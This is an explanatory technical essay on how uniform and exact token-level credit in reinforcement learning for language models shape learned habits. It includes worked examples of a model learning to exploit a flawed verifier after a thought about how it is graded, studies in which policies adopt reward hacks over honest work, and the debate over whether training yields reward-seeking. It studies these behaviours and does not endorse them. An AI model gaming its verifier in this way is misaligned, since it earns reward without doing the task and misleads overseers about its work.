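# Whether precise token-level credit changes which dispositions reinforcement learning instills

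## How reinforcement learning assigns credit to tokens, and the two arguments about it

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. They give the model a prompt, such as a mathematics problem or a request for a computer program, and the model writes a complete response, including any reasoning before the final answer. A verifier, which may be a simple program or another model, then assigns the reward. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the answer matches the answer key or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

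A response consists of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model produces one at a time. The verifier scores the response as a whole, but training has to adjust the probability of every token in it. Credit assignment is the problem of dividing the score among the tokens, and it gets harder as responses get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the subject, gives response lengths of about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. In one software-engineering setup it cites, agents used about 131,000 tokens over some 64 turns, and training may have only a single score for all of them.

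Most of this literature is about whether finer credit makes training faster or the model more accurate. A separate question is whether it also changes the model's dispositions, meaning tendencies that persist across situations, including ones absent from training. Two arguments about this start from the same few lines of mathematics. One is that finer credit keeps a model from learning useless habits, and the other is that it makes the model learn more precisely whatever behavior the verifier wrongly rewards.

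### The policy-gradient update

The model being trained is called the policy and written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Given the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the policy assigns a probability to every possible next token. The goal of training is to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over all the responses the policy might write, weighted by their probabilities.

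One round of training goes as follows. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and the verifier scores them. For each token in each response, the training program computes the gradient of the token's log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that most increases the chance of that token in that context. It multiplies this gradient by a number, the token's credit, adds up the results and moves the parameters a small step along the sum:

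$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $A_t$ is the credit assigned to $y_t$. Positive credit makes the token more likely in that context, and negative credit makes it less likely. A token with zero credit contributes nothing to the update.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo et al., 2026) shows why this recipe increases expected reward. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The gradient of the expected reward is the average, over responses, of the reward times the gradient of that sum. REINFORCE (1992), the oldest version, credits every token with the raw reward of the whole response.

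### Uniform credit and exact credit

The most common modern scheme is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each response with others to the same prompt. If the group's rewards are $R_1, \dots, R_G$, every token of response $i$ receives

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The DeepSeekMath runs sampled 64 responses per question. If 16 are right, each token in a right response gets a credit of about 1.73 and each token in a wrong one gets about −0.58. Under this method, called uniform credit, the key idea of a solution and a stray comma in the same response get the same number. Uniform credit became popular partly because its main predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network to estimate how well a half-written response is going. That network roughly doubles the memory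 and computation, as Shen and colleagues note, and it becomes unstable when rewards are rare or binary.

Exact credit starts from the idea of value. The value $V$ of a partial response is the expected reward if the current policy continues from there. The advantage of a token is the change it makes:

$$A_t = V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t})$$

A token's advantage is the value after the token minus the value before it, where the value after the last token is the reward. The advantage is positive for a token that commits the solution to a workable method, and zero for a token after which the policy succeeds exactly as often as before. The advantages along a response add up to $R - V(x)$, the response's reward minus the policy's average reward on that prompt. Exact credit divides this amount among the tokens, while uniform credit, leaving aside GRPO's division by the standard deviation, gives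 the full amount to each token.

These look like very different instructions, yet they have the same expected gradient. The reason takes two lines:

1. Whatever was already settled before token $t$ multiplies a term that averages to zero, because $\sum_a \pi(a)\nabla\log\pi(a) = \nabla\sum_a \pi(a) = \nabla 1 = 0$.
2. The reward, averaged over everything that can follow token $t$, equals the value after token $t$, by the definition of value.

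So replacing the reward with the value after the token minus the value before it doesn't change the average update. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) list the total reward, the advantage and the difference in value among several interchangeable weights for the policy gradient. They note that the advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance.

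Exact credit therefore changes the noise in training but not the objective. It follows that uniform credit does not, on average, reinforce a habit that has no effect on the reward. It reinforces the habit in every successful response that contains it, but responses without the habit succeed just as often. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) gives a similar account of real training runs, in which opposing updates cancel on tokens that good and bad responses share.

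In practice, GRPO satisfies the identity only approximately. It divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail, and it divides each response's update by the response's length. Both divisions change what training optimizes, regardless of how precise the token-level credit is, so a fair comparison has to hold them fixed.

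### Four changes under one name

Nobody can compute exact values for a real language model, so practical methods depart from the formula. The phrase "finer credit" covers at least four such departures, which have different consequences for the objective.

Some methods estimate the same advantage more accurately. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) stops at an intermediate point in a response, samples several new continuations from the policy and averages their rewards. This average is an unbiased estimate of the value at that point with any number of continuations, and more continuations reduce the noise. To save computation, the method assigns one advantage to each reasoning step rather than to each token.

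Using PPO's value network takes less compute, but the network's errors can bias the credit each token gets. Schulman and colleagues control the network's influence with a parameter, $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, each token's credit is the final reward minus the network's estimate at that point, which is noisy but unbiased however poor the network. At $\lambda = 0$, the credit is the difference between two successive estimates, which is much less noisy but inherits the network's errors. They regard bias as the worse problem, since it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited samples. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026), which presents one of the newest methods of this type, describes the same trade-off. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that value networks in mathematical reasoning barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps.

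Reallocation, by contrast, moves the credit a response has earned toward tokens that some measure marks as important. *Not only where, But when* (2026) surveys measures such as entropy, the policy's uncertainty about the next token. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) handles training with several rewards at once. Its method replays a response under two contexts that differ only in the information one verifier uses, scores each token by how far the two sets of predictions diverge, and places that verifier's reward mainly on the high-scoring tokens. Such weights generally break the equality in expectation. If the weight depends on which token the policy chose, training can systematically push the policy toward or away from a choice that makes no difference to the reward. Zhang warns against using "credit" for predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution alike, and this confusion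 does the most harm in reallocation.

Other methods add new rewards for intermediate steps. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a version of GRPO that uses a step grader, a learned model that scores each reasoning step. Each token's credit is the sum of the normalized step scores from that token on. Training then pushes the policy toward high step scores, which may or may not go with right answers. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) found that simply merging learned step rewards into the final reward gave only modest gains. It recommends making credit for steps depend on final success, to prevent what it calls "speculative reward exploitation". Added rewards are harmless if the bonus for each step is the change in some fixed score of the text so far, because the bonuses cancel along the way and leave the advantages unchanged. Schulman and colleagues take this result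 from earlier work on reward shaping.

The remaining change is to discount later reward. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks the credit that a token receives for distant effects, and effects much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps away get almost none. With $\gamma = 0.99$ that is about 100 tokens, or a short paragraph. Schulman and colleagues point out that discounting biases the gradient even when the value function is perfect. This bias might be useful for shaping dispositions, because a policy that gets no credit for setting up a later payoff is less likely to learn to set one up. But discounting changes the objective, so its effects are little evidence of what more precise credit would do.

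### Sparing incidental habits

One argument for finer credit is that it guards against habits that training strengthens by chance. Training uses a finite series of batches, so its updates can differ from the average update. Suppose that in one batch, by luck, most of the correct responses restate the question and most of the wrong ones do not. Uniform credit then strengthens restating, whereas exact credit would give the restatement zero in every batch. Another batch may weaken restating, but nothing returns the policy to its starting point, so chance changes can accumulate into a lasting habit. Once nearly every response restates the question, few samples lack the restatement, and training has few chances to undo the habit. Because the policy uses the same parameters in every context, a habit strengthened in mathematics may also appear in letters and code.

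*Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) describes a closely related effect, positive-credit contamination, in which unsound tokens in a correct response get the same positive credit as sound ones. In its comparison, credit based on each step's own reward did better than uniform credit throughout. The gap widened with longer responses and smaller groups, as expected if sampling noise is the cause. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) reports that 3.5% of reasoning spans were "distractors" whose removal improved performance, and suggests that current training may inadvertently reinforce such content. But the presence of distractors doesn't show that uniform credit put them there, because a pretrained model writes plenty of useless text before any reinforcement learning.

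The argument assumes that noise is large enough over a whole run to leave lasting habits, and that the finer estimate is accurate enough to give those habits almost no credit. The second assumption is demanding. If a token has no effect and the policy succeeds half the time at that point, estimating the values before and after it from eight continuations each typically gives an advantage that is off by about 0.25 in either direction. Uniform credit would be off by 0.5 before GRPO's rescaling. The finer estimate therefore halves the error, but doesn't bring it close to zero.

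### Sharpening exploits

The opposing argument concerns what the reward measures. Verifiers have flaws, and an exploit is a step that earns reward through such a flaw without doing the intended task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) constructs a clear example in which a model has to replace every digit in a string according to a rule, but the verifier checks only the last pair of the final answer. A response that gets that pair right by copying a hint receives the same reward as one that does the whole task.

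In the formula for exact credit, value means expected reward from the particular verifier used in training. A successful exploit raises that value nearly to the maximum, so exact credit assigns most of the response's advantage to the exploit and very little to the honest work around it. If the earlier steps had left the value unchanged, uniform credit would have given the exploit about as much, but it would have given the same amount to thousands of other tokens as well. The average pressure toward the exploit is equal under both methods, but the exploit stands out more clearly from the noise under exact credit, so training needs fewer samples to find it. Common optimizers widen this difference because they rescale updates by their recent size, so a less noisy gradient leaves more of each step for the exploit. Methods that reallocate a fixed total of credit go further, giving the tokens their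 measure singles out more than uniform credit would.

This argument also depends on accurate estimates and on a flaw that the policy sometimes finds on its own, since no scheme can credit a step that never occurs. It is compatible with the argument about habits. A model trained with precise credit against a flawed verifier could end up with fewer mannerisms that don't affect reward and also exploit the flaw more reliably.

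Others argue that finer credit reduces reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the reward. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that a single score for the whole response distinguishes too little among tokens, so a few patterns with outsized influence on the reward model can dominate training and raise the risk of hacking. This argument rests on an approximation rather than an experiment, and patterns that really influence the reward would also stand out under exact credit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists fine-grained credit among the remedies, citing results in which localized feedback improved alignment more than one reward per response did. But localized feedback adds new information. A person who marks the false sentence in an answer improves the reward itself, which redistributing a flawed score cannot do.

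### What reward does to a policy

The two arguments stem from an older dispute about what reinforcement learning produces. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that reward is a signal that updates a system, or "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that people are wrong to picture the trained system as wanting reward. An agent that gets reward for putting trash in a can was presumably processing trash and cans when it acted, so the update strengthens trash-related computation. The update strengthens thoughts about reward only if the agent had them and they helped produce the action.

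Turner also argues that selecting for reward doesn't favor a desire for reward over a desire for anything else that goes along with it. If an agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects equally for reaching red objects.

If reward reinforces the computations that preceded it, the placement of credit should matter a great deal, because it determines which computations are strengthened. But Turner withdrew the simplest version of this view in November 2022, noting that reward does not in general reinforce those computations. In GRPO, for example, if all 64 responses in a group earn a reward of 1, each reward equals the group's mean and no response is reinforced. In the revised essay, Turner says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. Even on this account, crediting a token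 does not necessarily reinforce the computation that produced it.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the training procedure still searches for policies that get a lot of reward. For a system that understands its situation well, choosing the actions it expects to bring reward will tend to score better than trying to complete the task, because the two differ wherever the reward is imperfect. Gradient descent should therefore favor the reward-directed policy over time. Christiano considers a policy's higher score a strong reason in itself to expect training to find it. Turner answered that this argument explains why an outcome should happen without tracing the causal steps that lead to it. An update that reinforces turning right toward a maze's exit has to build on features of the maze, but it doesn't similarly need features of the register that stores the reward.

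The equality in expectation gives Christiano's side some support. If exact and uniform credit push the same way on average, both favor whatever earns reward, and precision mostly affects how soon training gets there. But the equality applies to the average step from the current policy. Two runs that start alike but take different noisy steps produce different policies, which generate different responses and so get different gradients. If chance differences early in training determine which of several equally rewarded policies a run ends up with, as Turner's account would suggest, then less noise could change the result. Turner also allows that broad training might strengthen reward-directed thinking, since it would be useful in every task while each specialized skill is useful in one. Turner adds that starting from a pretrained language model raises questions the essay does not analyze.

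### Telling a changed disposition from faster learning

A method that learns faster will show more of nearly everything that training produces, good and bad, after the same number of steps. If the run with precise credit shows more exploits at step 1,000, that is therefore weak evidence of a different disposition, because the other run may show the same number at step 3,000.

A better comparison matches the runs by reward. Both start from the same model and use the same prompts, verifier and optimizer settings, and only the credit differs. At each level of training reward, the experimenter measures behavior in situations outside training, such as how often the model restates questions where restating is useless, or attempts the exploit after someone has repaired the verifier. If both runs show the same behavior at each level of reward, precise credit only got the model there sooner. If the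 behavior differs, and keeps differing across several repetitions with different random seeds, the credit changed what the model learned. The repetitions matter more than usual because finer credit itself alters the noise between runs. Even a difference only in speed can matter to a developer with a fixed training budget, because the model may learn the exploit before training ends with one method but not with the other.

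Kazemnejad and colleagues came close to this design. They kept PPO's settings and changed only the advantage estimate. At equal training accuracy, their models did better on test problems than models trained with standard PPO, and faster learning alone does not explain that gap. They measured accuracy in mathematics, so the result is direct evidence that precise credit can change generalization, but only indirect evidence about dispositions. Support for the two arguments is also inferred from the algebra and from experiments with other aims.

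## A worked example with an idle habit and an exploit

Two small calculations show how far each argument holds. Their numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

### An idle habit

Suppose a model restates the question in half of its responses, restating doesn't affect the reward, and the success rate stays at one half. The probability $p$ of restating depends on one adjustable number, the logit, which equals $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A logit of 0 gives a 50% chance of restating, 0.5 gives 62% and 2 gives 88%.

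Training uses one response per update and a learning rate of 0.05, the factor that scales each step. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logit is $1-p$ if the model restates and $-p$ if it doesn't, so here it is +0.5 or −0.5. Under uniform credit, the choice gets the reward minus the average reward, which is also +0.5 or −0.5. Each update therefore moves the logit by

$$0.05 \times (\pm 0.5) \times (\pm 0.5) = \pm 0.0125$$

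The logit rises when the model restates and succeeds, or doesn't restate and fails. Because restating doesn't affect success, this happens half the time, and the logit follows a random walk. Its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of updates, so after 1,600 updates it is 40 × 0.0125, or 0.5 logits. A typical run ends with the model restating about 38% or 62% of the time, and about one run in twenty ends below 27% or above 73%. Under exact credit, the value is the same before and after the choice, so the credit is zero and the habit stays at 50%.

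For comparison, take a token that raises the success rate by 0.1, from 45% without it to 55% with it. Its average push per update is 0.05 × $p(1-p)$ × 0.1, or 0.00125, under either kind of credit. After 1,600 updates it has gained about 2 logits, four times the typical drift of the idle habit. These first-order figures assume $p$ stays near one half. The steps shrink as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, which cuts the useful token's gain to about 1.6 logits.

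Averaging 64 responses in each update cuts the drift by a factor of eight, to about 0.06 logits, while the useful token gains as much as before. But this run uses 64 times as many responses. For a fixed total number of responses, the useful token's gain stays at about four times the drift whatever the batch size, so the improvement comes from the extra responses.

Some habits, such as hedging a sentence or choosing a dash over a comma, have many chances to appear in one response. If a habit has 16 independent chances per response and one logit controls them all, its drift is four times as large. By the same first-order estimate, that is about 2 logits, as much as the useful token gains.

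Real methods estimate the value, so they don't reach zero drift. With eight continuations before the choice and eight after it, the error of about 0.25 in the advantage leaves a drift of 0.25 logits. Keeping uniform credit and sampling 16 more full responses per update would instead cut the drift to about 0.12. The comparison is rough because continuations are shorter than full responses and one set can serve two neighboring steps. Still, a developer worried only about idle habits might do just as well by sampling more full responses.

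### Rewards that carry no information

When rewards are random, no token can influence them, so every habit is idle. Exact credit would be zero everywhere, and the model would not change. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with GRPO and random rewards. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Its habit of reasoning in code that it could not run also grew, from 65% of responses to more than 90%.

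So uniform credit can make a habit much more or less common even when the reward doesn't depend on it. But pure drift has no preferred direction, and these results suggest a bias. Shao and colleagues attribute the bias to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability. In their account, clipping favors behaviors that were already common. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved without it. They found that clipping makes the policy more predictable, which may or may not help accuracy.

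Chen and colleagues also analyze a policy with just two options under random rewards, the same situation as the idle habit. Without clipping, an update makes the choice more one-sided on average when the probability of the more common option is below about 82%, and less one-sided when it is above that level. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, treats the cause of the random-reward gains as an open question, with benchmark contamination and the strength of the starting model as rival explanations. The gains were also small or absent in several other model families.

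### Habits that travel with success

An idle habit is unrelated to reward. Many incidental behaviors are not idle in this sense, because they tend to occur in the same responses as something useful. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe their growth with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that an observer can read off the response itself, the change in its average level is

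$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where $s$ is the amount of the trait in a response and $\omega$ is the response's new probability divided by its old one. If training makes responses with the trait more likely, the trait spreads, whether or not it contributed to the reward.

In the first simulation, a policy chose among 16 answers to each of 512 prompts. A hidden quality determined the chance of reward, and the trait did not affect that chance. The trait still rose when it was positively correlated with quality and fell when the correlation was negative.

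Exact credit does not prevent this, because the average update is the same as under uniform credit. Suppose a model happens to work more carefully after a polite opening, and succeeds 55% of the time with the opening and 45% without it. The opening then gets the same credit as the useful token above and also gains 2 logits. Value depends on what the current policy does next, so exact credit rewards the opening even if the model could have worked just as carefully without it.

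Soubki and colleagues also trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint from the user in each prompt. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. When the training hints were right 50% of the time, one of three runs learned to follow almost every wrong hint in the test. Two of three did so at 75%, and two of three at 90%, but none did at 10% or 25%. Following a hint that is usually right earns reward, so exact credit would probably have reinforced it too. Runs with the same settings turned out differently, which shows how much chance can matter. Every run used the same kind of credit, so any claim about the effect of precision is an inference.

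Their measurements of neutral traits suggest that drift can be small. They tracked 15 internal features of a language model during 20 GRPO updates, and the five that were uncorrelated with reward at the start stayed close to their initial levels overall. But 20 updates is a short run, in which the random walk above would move only 0.06 logits.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar equation to forecast behavior in much larger training runs. A behavior's logit grows in proportion to $g\,\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of responses that show the behavior and $g$ is its reward advantage over the alternatives. A behavior with $g$ near zero should stay at its starting level. A companion equation for reward, with a constant fitted to one run, predicted gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. The company also forecast whether particular misbehaviors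 would grow or shrink. These tests are only indirect evidence that idle habits stay at their starting level, because they concern behaviors that the reward favors or disfavors and the equation has no term for noise.

### A thought about grading

Now suppose that a model has a 2% chance of writing "look at how this is graded" early in its reasoning. Half the time, this thought leads to an exploit that always earns a reward of 1. Every other path succeeds 40% of the time. The values are:

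- after the thought, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7
- at the start, 0.02 × 0.7 + 0.98 × 0.4 = 0.406

In a response that uses the exploit, exact credit is 0.7 − 0.406 = +0.294 for the thought, 1 − 0.7 = +0.300 for the exploit, and zero for every other token. Uniform credit gives every token 1 − 0.406 = +0.594. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes uniform credit as a token's own contribution plus the contributions of all other tokens. The thought's 0.594 is its own 0.294 plus the exploit's 0.300, while a filler word's 0.594 comes entirely from other tokens.

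Uniform credit thus gives the thought about twice as much in this response. It makes up the difference in other responses, as the four possible cases show:

| Response | Share of responses | Gradient of the thought's logit | Uniform credit | Exact credit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Thought, reward 1 | 1.4% | +0.98 | +0.594 | +0.294 |
| Thought, reward 0 | 0.6% | +0.98 | −0.406 | +0.294 |
| No thought, reward 1 | 39.2% | −0.02 | +0.594 | −0.006 |
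| No thought, reward 0 | 58.8% | −0.02 | −0.406 | −0.006 |

For both schemes, multiplying share, gradient and credit in each row and adding the rows gives 0.00588, before multiplying by the learning rate. A quicker way to get the same number is to multiply $p(1-p)$ by the difference in value, which gives 0.02 × 0.98 × (0.7 − 0.4).

The push from a single response is noisier under uniform credit, with a standard deviation of about 0.076, compared with 0.040 under exact credit. The average push reaches twice its standard error after about 670 responses with uniform credit and 190 with exact credit, a reduction by a factor of about 3.5. Exact credit can't reduce the number much further, because most of the remaining noise comes from how rarely the thought occurs.

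### Moving the whole budget onto two tokens

The equality fails when a method keeps the response's total credit fixed at its uniform value but redistributes it among tokens. In a response of 100 tokens, the total is 100 × 0.594, or 59.4. If the method splits this equally between the thought and the exploit, each gets 29.7, which is 50 times its uniform credit and about 100 times its exact credit. If the method splits the total equally between the thought and the next step in every response that contains the thought, the average push on the thought rises from 0.00588 to about 0.29.

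Some published methods conserve a budget of this kind. In *ARCA* (2026), the weights in a response add up to one. Uniform credit therefore gives each of 100 tokens a weight of 1/100, and a weight of 1/2 would be the fiftyfold increase. *TIDE* (2026) keeps the average weight at one, and gives more to "pivotal exploratory tokens" and less to grammatical ones. An exploit would get more credit only if the method's measure picked it out, and the increase would usually be far less than fiftyfold. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) also conserves the budget but gives less credit to the tokens with the highest sensitivity scores, so it would weaken the pressure on an exploit that scored high.

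Reallocation can also create idle habits. Suppose the model makes a meaningless yes/no word choice just after the thought. Responses that get this far do 0.294 better than average, whichever word they contain. With equal weights, the pushes toward "yes" and "no" cancel. If the measure instead gives "yes" a weight of 2 and "no" a weight of 0, the average push toward "yes" is 0.25 × 2 × 0.294, or about 0.15, each time the thought occurs, and more sampling will not remove this bias.

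GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a related effect across prompts, even with uniform credit. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a lone success among 16 responses gets a credit of 3.87, while each success in an evenly split group gets 1. If the model can't solve a problem honestly, the lone success may well be the exploit.

### Estimates, clipping and optimizers

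Errors in the value estimate can change which part of the exploit the model learns. Suppose a value network was trained mostly on honest work and estimates 0.4 both before and after the thought about grading. If training relies entirely on the network's estimates, the thought gets no credit, and the exploit gets +0.6. The model then learns to use the exploit whenever it thinks about grading. With accurate credit, it would also learn to think about grading more often.

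Clipping would soften an extreme reallocation. With a typical limit of 20% on the change in a token's probability, a thought at 2% can rise to about 2.4% before further updates on the same batch stop reinforcing it. The limit doesn't affect the first update on a batch, because clipping compares the new policy with the old one and the two are still identical. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* makes the general point that clipping does little to restrain large credits for this reason.

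The choice of optimizer matters even for exact credit. Adam, the usual choice, takes larger steps on average when the gradient is less noisy. Consider a parameter that affects only the thought's logit, and ignore Adam's averaging of past gradients. With one response per update, the average step is about 1.9 times as large under exact credit as under uniform credit. With 64 responses per update, it is about 1.4 times as large. The exploit therefore spreads faster under exact credit.

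Plain gradient descent (SGD) does not rescale updates in this way. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Need Adam?* that SGD matched or beat AdamW, a common version of Adam, in reinforcement learning on language models of up to 8 billion parameters, though SGD needed a much larger learning rate. An experimenter could therefore compare the two kinds of credit under SGD to exclude this effect.

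Adam can also move tokens that the policy never sampled. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the credits add up to less than zero, Adam raises all these tokens by about the same amount, while the effect under SGD is negligible. GRPO's credits add up to zero within a group, but a token-level scheme's credits might not. If they add up to less than zero, the scheme could make rare thoughts more common for reasons unrelated to their value.

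Less noise may also let a developer raise the learning rate. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) links lower gradient variance to more stable training. In the grading example, exact credit at about 1.9 times the learning rate would produce as much noise per step in the thought's logit as uniform credit at the original rate. Both the exploit and honest skills would develop faster at the higher rate.

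The equality holds for every parameter, however many contexts share it. Sharing only spreads the effects of noise and bias from one context to others.

### Two behaviors with the same reward

Even without noise, training can strengthen a behavior just because the model started with more of it. The research group Geodesic shows this with a toy policy that chooses among three options. Two earn the same high reward, and the third earns less. During training, the high-reward option that was more likely at the start comes to dominate.

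The push on each option's logit is its probability times its advantage. Say the model solves a task by method A 30% of the time, solves it by method B 20% of the time, and otherwise fails. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. The average reward is 0.5, so both methods have an advantage of 0.5. The push is 0.15 on method A and 0.10 on method B, so the gap between their logits keeps growing as long as the policy sometimes fails.

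This result differs from the idle habit, which had no average push, because the policy makes its choices differently. In Geodesic's model, one choice determines both the method and whether it succeeds, so method A gains the larger share of the probability that failure loses. If the policy instead chose first whether to solve the task and then, separately, which method to use, the choice of method would not affect reward and would get no average push. Language models may choose in both ways to some extent. Geodesic lists other ways of representing the policy among the open questions and warns that the toy model does not prove that the same effect occurs in language models.

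Exact credit can't remove the starting favorite's advantage here, because the whole response is a single action, so exact and uniform credit are the same. Exact credit could matter in longer responses, where it reduces noise. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started with two equally likely high-reward options ended up favoring different ones, and their final preferences varied less with larger batches and smaller steps. More precise credit should also reduce this variation, though this is an inference.

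The group also gave honest work an average reward of 0.8 and a hack a reward of 1. From equal starting probabilities, the policy learned the hack. When the hack started out rare, the policy learned honest work first and moved to the hack only after much more training. Noise doesn't always protect against exploits, because with small batches some runs found the hack early by chance, even from starting points where the policy stayed honest throughout the simulation without noise.

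The grading example has the same slow start. With a learning rate of 0.05 and the values held fixed, the thought takes about 3,800 updates to grow from 2% to 50% on its average path, and it needs nearly half of those updates to get from 2% to 4%. Halving its starting probability would delay it by about as many updates as the whole rise from 2% to 50% takes.

Geodesic applies the same model to motives. If a wish to help and a wish for reward produce the same actions in training, they earn the same reward, and whichever is more common at the start becomes dominant. Token-level credit could separate them only if they led to different tokens with different values. *Physics of RL*, another toy model, explores how the variety of training tasks might change the outcome.

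### Which premises survive

The premise that holds up for habits is that sampling noise under uniform credit can cause lasting changes in behavior that doesn't affect reward. This matters most when a habit has many chances to appear in each response and when a run uses few samples, so a developer who already trains on very large batches would gain little from precise credit. The broader premise, that precise credit removes whatever did not help, fails for habits that predict success under the current policy and for advantages the model had at the start.

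For exploits, the premise that exact credit makes the exploit easier to detect holds, but the premise that it pushes harder on average is false. In the example, exact credit needs 190 responses that offer a chance to learn the exploit, while uniform credit needs 670. A run with 300 such responses could therefore end with different behavior under the two schemes, even though longer training would bring them together. Reallocation changes the average push, so it can affect more than speed, but whether it favors the exploit depends on what its measure singles out. None of the experiments above varied the precision of credit while holding the rest of training fixed, so their support for either argument is indirect.

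## Mathematics training with one score per answer and with a value for each step

Mathematics is convenient for comparing uniform credit with finer credit because a program can check the answers. The three studies below trained models on mathematics problems. They measured accuracy and, in some cases, the length and form of responses, the policy's randomness, and its distance from the initial model. None tested for a disposition that matters to alignment, such as reward-seeking, so anything they suggest about dispositions is an inference from the behaviors they measured directly.

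### How tokens in a batch affect one another

*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* recorded the log-probability of every token in a batch just before and just after a single GRPO update. Nearly half of the tokens moved against the sign of their credit, though one would expect uniform credit to make nearly all the tokens of a right answer more likely. The paper calls this token flipping and found it in three Qwen models. Right and wrong responses had very similar shares of tokens that became more or less likely, and the changes were of similar size. Training on the right responses alone removed most of the flipping, so it seems to come from an interaction between right and wrong responses.

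The interaction follows from the update rule. All tokens share the same parameters, so a step that raises the probability of one token also changes the others. To first order, the log-probability of token $j$ changes by

$$\Delta \log p_j \;\approx\; \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j\,\lVert g_j\rVert^2 + \sum_{k\neq j} A_k\; g_j\cdot g_k\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch and $g_j$ is the gradient of token $j$'s log-probability. The first term is the effect of the token's own credit. The sum adds the effects of all the other tokens, each weighted by how far its gradient points the same way as $g_j$. A batch contains many thousands of tokens, so the sum can outweigh the first term.

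Calculating these overlaps for a whole model takes a lot of computation, so the researchers approximated them with the last layer, which turns the policy's internal state into token probabilities. In that layer, the overlap is the similarity of the internal states at the two positions, multiplied by a factor that depends on the predicted probabilities. If the same token appears at both positions, with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the factor is $(1-p)(1-q)$. A token with a 30% probability at both positions gives 0.49, while one with a 99% probability gives 0.0001. For two different tokens, the factor is usually close to zero. Tokens therefore influence each other mainly when they are identical, appear in similar contexts and were uncertain choices in both.

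To test this, the researchers picked a token, removed a set of other tokens from the update and checked whether the picked token became less likely. It did in 50.2% of cases when the removed tokens were random, which is about chance, and in 75.0% when they were identical to the picked token and the policy had predicted them with low confidence. Sets that met only one of these two conditions gave 66% and 43%. The test used plain gradient descent because Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the sign of the gradient, which would have hidden the differences between tokens. The effect could be stronger or weaker under Adam, which most training runs use.

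### What cancels and what survives

Suppose four of the eight responses in a group are right, so GRPO gives each right response a credit of +1 and each wrong one −1. All eight open with the same stock phrase, but only three, all of them right, check a special case. The opening gets four pushes up and four down, which cancel if the contexts are similar. The check gets three pushes up and none down. If training used only the right responses, the opening would get four pushes up and the check three, so training would reinforce the useless phrase more than the check.

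In general, if $m_i$ is the amount of some feature in response $i$ and $\bar m$ is its average in the group, the net push on the feature is

$$S = \sum_i A_i\, m_i = \sum_i A_i\,(m_i - \bar m)$$

The two sums are equal because the credits in a group add up to zero. Up to a constant factor, they equal the covariance between the feature and the credit, the same quantity that governed traits in the Price equation. This covariance is zero for features equally common in right and wrong responses and positive for features more common in right ones.

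The researchers tested this prediction by running two updates from the same checkpoint on the same batch. One update used only the right responses and mostly boosted symbols, determiners and other formatting tokens. The other used all responses and shifted the boosts toward nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that link reasoning steps. Since nothing else differed, the wrong responses must have caused the shift. This is direct evidence that, at least within one update, uniform credit has more token-specific effects than it appears to, and that failed responses do much to limit formatting habits.

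Uniform credit also tended to boost the more useful tokens, but only very weakly in any one update. The researchers estimated each token's value by sampling 256 continuations from just before it and 256 from just after it. On average, boosted tokens did more for the success rate than suppressed tokens, in both right and wrong responses. But the gap was only a few thousandths in the comparisons across batch sizes. The estimate for a single token is typically off by about 0.04 when the policy solves the problem half the time, so the gap shows up only in averages over many tokens.

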